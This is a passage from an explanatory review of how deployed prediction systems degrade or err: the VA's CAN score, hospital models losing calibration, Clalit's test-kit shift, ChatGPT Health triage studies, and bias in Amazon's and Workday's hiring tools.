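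This explains why an attempted repair failed. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 input categories that had shifted markedly by 2020 or were otherwise likely to contribute to the drift. Many reflected changes in how veterans used health care, such as fewer office visits and more telehealth, and others were laboratory results and vital signs. They retrained the model on the 2016 data, leaving out first all of these inputs and then one type at a time, but no version reduced the drift. Changing the inputs can change which veterans are in the top tenth, but it cannot make up for a fall in the number of cases.

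### Whether the model got worse

The algorithm ranked patients about equally well throughout the period Kolla and colleagues studied, so their description of the results as a deterioration in its performance is misleading about the ranking. The AUROC was stable, and sensitivity stayed between 47% and 50%. Sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 48.0% between the last two Decembers, but the confidence interval was consistent with no change. The ranking even worked fairly well for a disease that did not exist when the VA built the model. Among 6,591 veterans who tested positive for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, Osborne and colleagues found that CAN's one-year mortality score predicted death with an AUROC of 0.80, although it was weaker for intensive care (0.69) and mechanical ventilation (0.63).

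The predicted probabilities did become less accurate. In 2018, the average predicted risk matched the base rate almost exactly, but by 2020 it was about 25% too high. Kolla and colleagues found that the miscalibration was in the groups with the highest predicted risk, where it matters most for care. The VA could recalibrate the probabilities, but this would normally leave the veterans ranked in the same order, so the same people would be on the high-risk list. Flagging fewer than a tenth of patients would probably raise the PPV, but the VA would miss more true cases.

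Whatever the cause, the list had become less useful to a care team. A nurse who phoned everyone on it would have made about 5.5 calls for each true case in 2016 and 7 in 2020.

The false positives also probably include veterans who were ill enough to need a hospital but stayed at home. In March and April 2020, VA admissions fell by 40% for heart attacks, 49% for heart failure and 52% for strokes, largely because patients were avoiding hospitals. Flagging these veterans counts as an error because hospitalization is used as a proxy for the need for care, and the pandemic made that proxy less reliable.

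The falling PPV also affected a measure of care quality. The VA tracks what share of high-risk veterans receive palliative care. In Kolla and colleagues' version of this measure, the share hardly changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. A manager looking only at this share would not have seen that false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who received palliative care, so the measure no longer described the same kind of patient.

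The measure was crude from the start. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* notes that many veterans with high CAN scores have no life-threatening illness and score highly because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions. Veterans can also benefit from palliative care even if they will not die or enter hospital within 90 days, so a veteran counted as a false positive in these data did not necessarily get the wrong care.

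### Four unchanged systems in one organization

A model's performance can also deteriorate while the base rate stays nearly constant. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after a large health care organization deployed them. System A predicted which inpatients would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used features of CT and MRI scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during the study, and the base rates moved by less than one percentage point.

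| | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, before deployment | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| System A, first six months | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| System A, after six months | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| System B, before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| System B, first six months | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| System B, after six months | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of both systems fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error, but both calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital tracking only the AUROC would have noticed almost no change. The slopes later fell to about 0.7, while the AUROCs ended 0.04 and 0.05 below their starting values.

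Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before the ability to rank patients does. System C shows a milder form of this pattern, with its calibration slope falling from 1.02 to 0.85 and its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.82. System D fits the pattern poorly. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of any system, while its calibration slope fell from 1.03 to 0.89. Calibration may therefore not give the first warning of failure in a model that depends on scans.

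Some of the early loss may have been present on the first day, because the starting figures come from tests before deployment, which tend to overstate a model's performance. Kopanitsa repeated the comparison using different periods of early deployment. On average across the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its starting value over the first three months, 0.11 over the first six and 0.14 over the first nine. The continuing fall happened while the systems were in use, so it is better evidence of decay than the initial gap.

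A slope of 0.7 is not unusual for a model used in a new setting. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes from 0.37 to 0.85. The slopes for Systems A and B reached similar values even though both systems were still used in the organization that had tested them.

### What a slope of 0.7 means near a threshold

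Suppose System A's predictions are still right for a patient at the base rate of about 9%, but its calibration slope has fallen to 0.7. Each patient's true log-odds are then only 0.7 times as far from the base rate's log-odds as the predicted log-odds are. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of 33%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 3% has a true risk of about 4%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

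Suppose also that staff act at a predicted risk of 20%. A patient with that predicted risk has a true risk of only 16%, and the true risk reaches 20% only when the predicted risk reaches 27%. Patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 27% now set off alerts that the hospital did not intend. If the threshold is 5% instead, a patient with a predicted risk of 4% sets off no alert, even though the true risk is just over 5%. The same loss of calibration can cause false alarms in one hospital and missed patients in another, depending on their thresholds.

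Kopanitsa gives no formula for the intercepts. If they are the usual kind, with the slope held at 1, System A overestimated risk on average, so the patient at the 20% threshold probably had a true risk even lower than 16%.

Some researchers estimate the slope and intercept together, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* does. If System A's figures were estimated this way, a predicted risk of 20% would be nearly correct, but a predicted risk of 5% would mean a true risk of about 8%. Most patients have low predicted risks, so System A would have underestimated the risk for most of them. Either way, its calibration had got worse, but a hospital would need to know which interpretation was right before deciding whether to raise or lower its threshold.

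### Missing and late inputs

To find what had changed while calibration declined, Kopanitsa also compared each system's calibration slope with changes in its patients and in the data that reached the model. In the table, a more negative number means a closer association with a falling slope.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
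| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in the base rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late inputs tracked the decline better than patient mix did, although delays had little association with it in System C. In Systems A and B, the inputs increasingly missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out each in turn, measures of data flow explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, and measures of patient mix explained 5% to 7%.

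A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but outcomes took up to two weeks to arrive for System B and up to eight weeks for System C. According to Kopanitsa, missing and late inputs increased either before calibration declined or at the same time. An increase at the same time would not predict the decline, but a hospital could still use it to learn of the decline before the outcomes arrived.

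Late inputs can make a model's predictions misleading, as happened with BEACON, which warns of circulatory failure in intensive care patients at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined BEACON's predictions for 212 admissions using MedLog, a logging standard that the paper proposes. When patients were within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their latest lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old.

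The researchers think that the model partly uses recent testing as a sign that clinicians are worried. When nobody has ordered a test for a day, the score falls, and a doctor could easily take this as a sign that the patient is doing better. BEACON's developers had looked for this effect and found it minor, but they had left out moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem occurs.

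BEACON's fault was discovered late, but a model with the same fault could also lose accuracy over time. If a laboratory slowed down or a ward began to order fewer tests, the model's scores would fall even though the patients were as ill as before.

Kopanitsa's evidence that this kind of change caused the decline in the four systems is much weaker. All four belonged to one organization, and the paper does not identify them, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a new records system explains most of the result. The analysis is also only correlational. Missing inputs increased over the same months as calibration declined, and anything else that changed steadily during that time would show a similar association. The pooled analysis adjusts for time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Evidence that calibration recovered once the missing data were restored would be more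 convincing, but Kopanitsa did not test this.

### A new test kit at Clalit

At Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, the cause of a shift is known exactly. Noori and colleagues describe a gradient-boosted model with 48 inputs that Clalit uses to predict which chronically ill patients will be hospitalized within a year, so that nurses can follow up with those at highest risk. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and tested it on data from the following year before deployment.

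One of the inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. In March 2023, Clalit switched all its LDH testing to a new kit, which gave results with a different distribution. These results replaced the old ones gradually, as patients had new tests. Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs and detected the shift in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. If Clalit had relied on outcomes, it would have waited until March 2024 for a full year of follow-up on even the first patients with new results.

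To test the new kit's effect, the researchers ran the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new values. After 18 months, the uncorrected predictions differed from the corrected ones by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. These differences are small for a model that helps decide who gets a nurse's follow-up every six months to two years, although a few patients close to a cut-off might have moved to a different group. The simulation measured only how far the scores moved, not whether the model became less accurate. The researchers note that a similar shift in a more important input could have done more harm.

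Clalit's monitoring worked because the change was in the inputs. The same method would probably have missed the largest drop in the PPV of the VA's score. The December 2019 scores used data from before the pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues found that most of the input shifts came a year later. By then the PPV had already fallen from 18.4% to 15.7%, because fewer veterans went into hospital or died in the months after the VA scored them.

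## ChatGPT Health and the sorting of medical emergencies

ChatGPT Health gives its advice directly to patients, whereas hospital risk scores go to staff, who decide what to do about them. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and health apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also says that physicians helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, which is a form of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency.

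Only a small group of early users had access to ChatGPT Health at first. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports 40 million daily users within weeks, but this figure probably counts everyone who asked ChatGPT about health.

### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January 2026 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack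 of insurance. Each of the resulting 960 messages was sent in a new conversation.

ChatGPT Health had to answer each message with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). Three physicians had already decided which answers were correct. They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the cases, and the main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer.

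| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies (52%), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It chose level C for all 33. It over-triaged 83 of the 128 nonurgent cases, mostly by recommending a scheduled visit to a doctor, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

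Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the pattern to a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in the training data. The individual cases suggest that the errors at the two ends had different causes. At the nonurgent end, the main problem was missing information. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these cases when given only the symptoms, but 34% when also given test results. For example, it usually told a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor within two days, as many doctors probably would, but never did so when the message included a negative strep test.

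Test results did not reduce under-triage of the emergencies, which was 56% with them and 47% without. The four emergency cases covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down. All five ketoacidosis errors came in the version with test results, some of which ChatGPT Health called reassuring.

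The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these in the main result would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), so the 52% is a poor estimate of how the product handles emergencies in general.

In a separate test, a banner directing users to a suicide and crisis hotline appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 variants, but in none of them once normal laboratory results were added. The researchers say the banner appeared less often when the risk was higher, because it appeared in one of the six cases in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the other eight. Those numbers are too small to establish that pattern. The effect of the laboratory results is much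 stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable, since normal results do not make someone less suicidal.

### The reply from Macquarie University

In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the measured error depends on this format. The team, at Macquarie University in Sydney, could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so they gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each of the 60 published cases.

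They tried four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second was the same prompt without the instructions about how to answer. The other two put each case in a patient's own words, with one letting the model answer freely and the other requiring a single letter. Two other language models then matched each free answer to a letter. The table shows how often the six models chose the emergency department in the four emergency cases, and gives both counts where the two judging models disagreed.

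| | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
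| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the same patients and models, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. Accuracy over all 60 cases varied much less, from 79% to 84%. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same 60 messages in the Mount Sinai data, close to the six models' 82% with the original prompt.

Every free answer that counted as under-triage was scored as level C, "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. The scale has no level between C and "now", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. About 60% of all free answers made escalation depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.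 In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after the first answer.

Some models did better with free answers in an earlier experiment, in which the Macquarie team asked each model 25 times about the team's own asthma case. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both recommended it all 25 times when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The team originally concluded that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite.

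The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because each format produced new answers.

### What the reply leaves standing

The reply does not explain how ChatGPT Health answered the version of the asthma case that included test results. With the original prompt, all six models sent this patient to the emergency department in every run. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variants, and it chose level C in the same variant that the other models got right. The format was the same, so the difference must come from the product or the model behind it. The symptom-only asthma case is weaker evidence against ChatGPT Health, because the other models also tended to fail it.

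Doctors disagree about whether level C was wrong for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case, but the one physician who audited answers for the Macquarie team did not think the case required an emergency department. The Macquarie team's reply also has no bearing on the crisis banner, which is part of the ChatGPT product and not of the models the team tested.

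ChatGPT Health may have recognized the danger but set too high a threshold for sending someone to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the product. For each case, they asked the model for the probability of an emergency in one query and a recommendation in another. They then told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A ratio of ten means referring anyone whose risk is above one in eleven, by the same arithmetic as for the ovarian tumours. With these instructions, the model sent about 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without making any more unnecessary referrals.

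All the models in the study ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, although these figures are based on the same four emergency cases. The threshold explains only part of the failure, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Other chatbots can show nearly the opposite pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases, using a similar four-level scale. Accuracy was 94% for emergencies but only 20% for level B, which in this study meant an assessment within a week. Of the 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels, which again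 suggests that the problem is the thresholds.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In the missed cases, they often recognized that the patient was deteriorating severely but chose level C because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. Results were similar when the chatbots were asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a rating on the four-level scale, and they caught 96% of emergencies. However, the messages were unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words and every fact needed for the decision.

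The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 misses, but they also did so in 95.6% of all their ratings. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, all 23 misses would still come with high confidence about a third of the time. For a user, stated confidence is therefore almost useless as a warning. Some newer models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026), a test based on patient records, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they severely under-triaged a patient than when they were right. Most of the models it could compare were at least as confident when they made this error.

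### OpenAI's response and data from real users

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the Mount Sinai study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in the real world. A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the product was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

The objection is fair about the format, but real conversations can also make the results worse. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomized trial with 1,298 British adults. Given the full text of ten medical scenarios, three chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. When participants described the scenarios to the chatbots, the figure fell to 34%, partly because participants left out important details. They chose the right course of action 44% of the time, no better than people who used their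 usual sources, typically a search engine.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the closest thing to a record of actual use. It analyzes the chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 health conversations. A language model rated about one in five of these conversations as high-risk. The share rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but this is weak evidence that the advice got worse. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations would tend to look riskier. The ratings measure the risk in the advice, not what happened to the people who received it.

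According to eWeek, a pastor has sued OpenAI in Florida, claiming that advice from an earlier version of ChatGPT delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lung. No court finding or patient follow-up supports an estimate of how often patients are harmed. The triage studies tested models or a deployed product with written cases, so they do not show that any patient was harmed. They also do not show that performance worsened over time. The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health within four days of its launch, so any faults it found were there from the start.

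### When the vendor replaces the model

OpenAI has changed the product since Mount Sinai tested it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free users got a new model in March 2026 and another in May. On 23 July, the company opened a redesigned version to American adults. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health space, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation. The redesigned version runs on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users.

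OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when someone needs urgent care, and that physicians found it missed fewer warning signs than older models or other physicians did. Outside evidence is limited but fairly encouraging. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases (8%). Mount Sinai used different cases, so comparing its 52% with this 8% does not measure improvement.

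A hospital could run version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently beside version 1 and decide when to switch. ChatGPT users have no such choice, and a new model can change the advice for all of them at once. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots in four model families and found that the share of emergencies caught rose by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by 3.6 points in the other. Yamin and colleagues found that the implicit threshold for sending someone to hospital also varied between models, so replacing a model can change the threshold unintentionally.

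Parts of the product other than the model can also change. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions, safety filters and the rules that route a question to one model or another, any of which a company may alter without notice. The paper calls for stable version identifiers, public records of changes that affect health advice, and continued monitoring after release. Without these, researchers whose result differs from an earlier study's cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the product has changed. Yamin and colleagues could not exactly reproduce ChatGPT Health because the tested version was no longer accessible and OpenAI had not disclosed its configuration.

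Replacing the model also makes decay harder to define. An early and a late measurement of the VA's risk score cover the same formula applied to different patients, whereas ChatGPT may be a different model by the later measurement. A check for shifts in the inputs, like the one that worked at Clalit, would not reveal that change. Rerunning a fixed set of cases after each update would, but public cases such as Mount Sinai's may end up in a later model's training data.

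Companies that build on a model through a programming interface can partly protect themselves against changes to it. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) reports that prompts that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed further adjustment with GPT-5. It recommends using a dated version of a model and testing again whenever the model changes or an unannounced update seems likely. But companies can use a dated version only as long as the vendor offers it. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat a few failed trials from March, two of their 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service they had used.

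## Résumé screening at Amazon and Workday, and New York's audit law

Employers can seldom check whether a résumé screening tool chose correctly, because they learn how well people do the job only for those they hire. Most of what outsiders know about faults in these tools therefore concerns whether they pass over women, older applicants or racial minorities more often than others. The best-known case, at Amazon, became public because insiders talked to a journalist. The largest is a lawsuit against Workday that has not reached trial.

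### Amazon's experiment

In 2014, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate its search for talent. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software gave applicants one to five stars.

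By 2015, Amazon had realized that its résumé-screening software was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon had trained it on résumés received over ten years, most of them from men.

A shortage of women in the training data does not by itself produce a penalty. Dastin does not say which outcome the models predicted, and the penalty could have arisen in two ways. If the label was recruiters' past decisions, and recruiters had turned down women more often than similar men, the models would have learned to do the same. Even without past prejudice, the models could have penalized women by favoring résumés like those in the training data. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated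 Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that does this is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

For example, suppose women make up 10% of past hires and 30% of new applicants, and one woman in five has the word "women's" on her résumé. The word then appears on 2% of past hires' résumés and 6% of new applicants'. A model that favors applicants who resemble past hires will count the word against them because it is three times as common among applicants as among hires. This would happen even if the company had always hired men and women at the same rate.

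The models also gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code. Such skills do little to distinguish applicants, so the models relied more on wording. One of Dastin's sources said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. A résumé contains many traces of gender, including sports, societies, career breaks and those verbs. If engineers delete one trace and retrain the model on the same outcomes, it can put more weight on the others. The problem is in what the model learns to predict, and newer systems still have it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on AI recruitment,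 points out that labels based on behaviour, such as clicks and applications, mix up who is qualified with who happened to be seen and who was interested.

Besides its gender bias, Amazon's software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Fixing the bias alone would not have enabled it to pick good candidates. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

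Whether this was a failure after deployment depends on what recruiters did with the ratings. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The two accounts are compatible if recruiters used the software to find people and then judged them separately. Even then, recruiters would have treated people differently by seeing some names and not others.

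The Amazon case is best described as a faulty experiment that may have affected some real applicants. Nobody has published how many, or whether recruiters saw the ratings before or after the edits. The fault came from the training data rather than from decay over time, and Amazon's own specialists found it within about a year of starting the project. The case helps explain how such a fault arises and why deleting words does not fix it. It is much weaker evidence that hiring software discriminates in practice, though people often cite it as proof of that.

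### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs and handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, drawing on Reuters). Other applicants have since joined the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, which now includes claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

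The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday got the last two when it acquired HiredScore in 2024.

The legal theory is disparate impact, under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but in July 2024 she let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reports that she found it plausible that Workday acts as the employers' agent,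 which would make the discrimination laws apply to it directly.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias much as Amazon's tool did. Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the software compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants. It also said the tools are not trained to use "or even identify" race, age or disability.

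That last point is a limited defence, because Amazon's models picked up the word "women's" without being programmed to identify women, and a graduation year indicates an applicant's approximate age. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. But this does not show that Workday's tools respond to such signals, and no court has found that they do.

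### What the court has decided

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action. People must choose to join a collective action, whereas a class action usually covers everyone who fits its definition. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is close to plausibility and that the only consequence of certification is a notice to people who might want to join. A Workday spokesperson accurately told KEYT that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

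The collective is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the order, applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Judge Lin left the parties to agree on what counts as a recommendation. A "low" match might not count as one, but "good" and "fair" matches are harder to classify.

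The collective excludes people rejected only by criteria the employer had chosen. For those people, according to the order, Workday's software would be no different from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. The central factual dispute is over the software's role in rejections. Workday argues that its customers control how the features work, while the plaintiffs say the software takes part in the decision.

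Workday also argued that employers use the features in ways too different to count as one policy. Judge Lin answered that the plaintiffs could prove an overall effect statistically even if some employers showed none. She did not decide whether the system operates in a unified way, and said Workday could present evidence on this later.

Several rulings in 2026 decided which claims could continue. In March, HR Dive reports, Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*., she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under that law. An appeals court could therefore still overturn the legal basis for the age claims after years of work on the evidence.

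The ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt mainly with California law. Workday argued that this law could not protect people outside California who had applied for jobs in other states. Judge Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first show that its customers broke the law.

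In the same ruling, Judge Lin allowed one plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, to claim that the software picked up indirect signs of ill health. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

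### The motion to break up the collective

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to decertify the collective, which would leave its members to sue individually, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide class actions. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. The court looks at the evidence at this second stage, so Workday's objections carry more weight than they did in 2025.

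Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of people who joined the case. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the challenged features, and many of the rejections must have had another cause.

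Workday adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the tools. This is weak evidence that the tools have no effect. An applicant with a 4% chance of an offer from each employer without the tools and a 2% chance from each employer with them would average two offers from 50 applications to the first group and one from 50 to the second. The tools would have halved this applicant's chances, but a difference of one offer could easily be due to luck.

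Mobley's record of rejections is also weak evidence, for a similar reason. According to Columbus' BIN 1230, the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of an offer, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But chances differ greatly between people and jobs. If the chance were 2% per application, 13% of applicants would be rejected 100 times in a row even without discrimination.

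A comparison of pass rates by age would be far more informative, but nobody has presented one. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years and work history could be used to estimate age. This might work reasonably well for the merits too, although people who finish a degree late would look younger than they are.

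Workday tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to demand it from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

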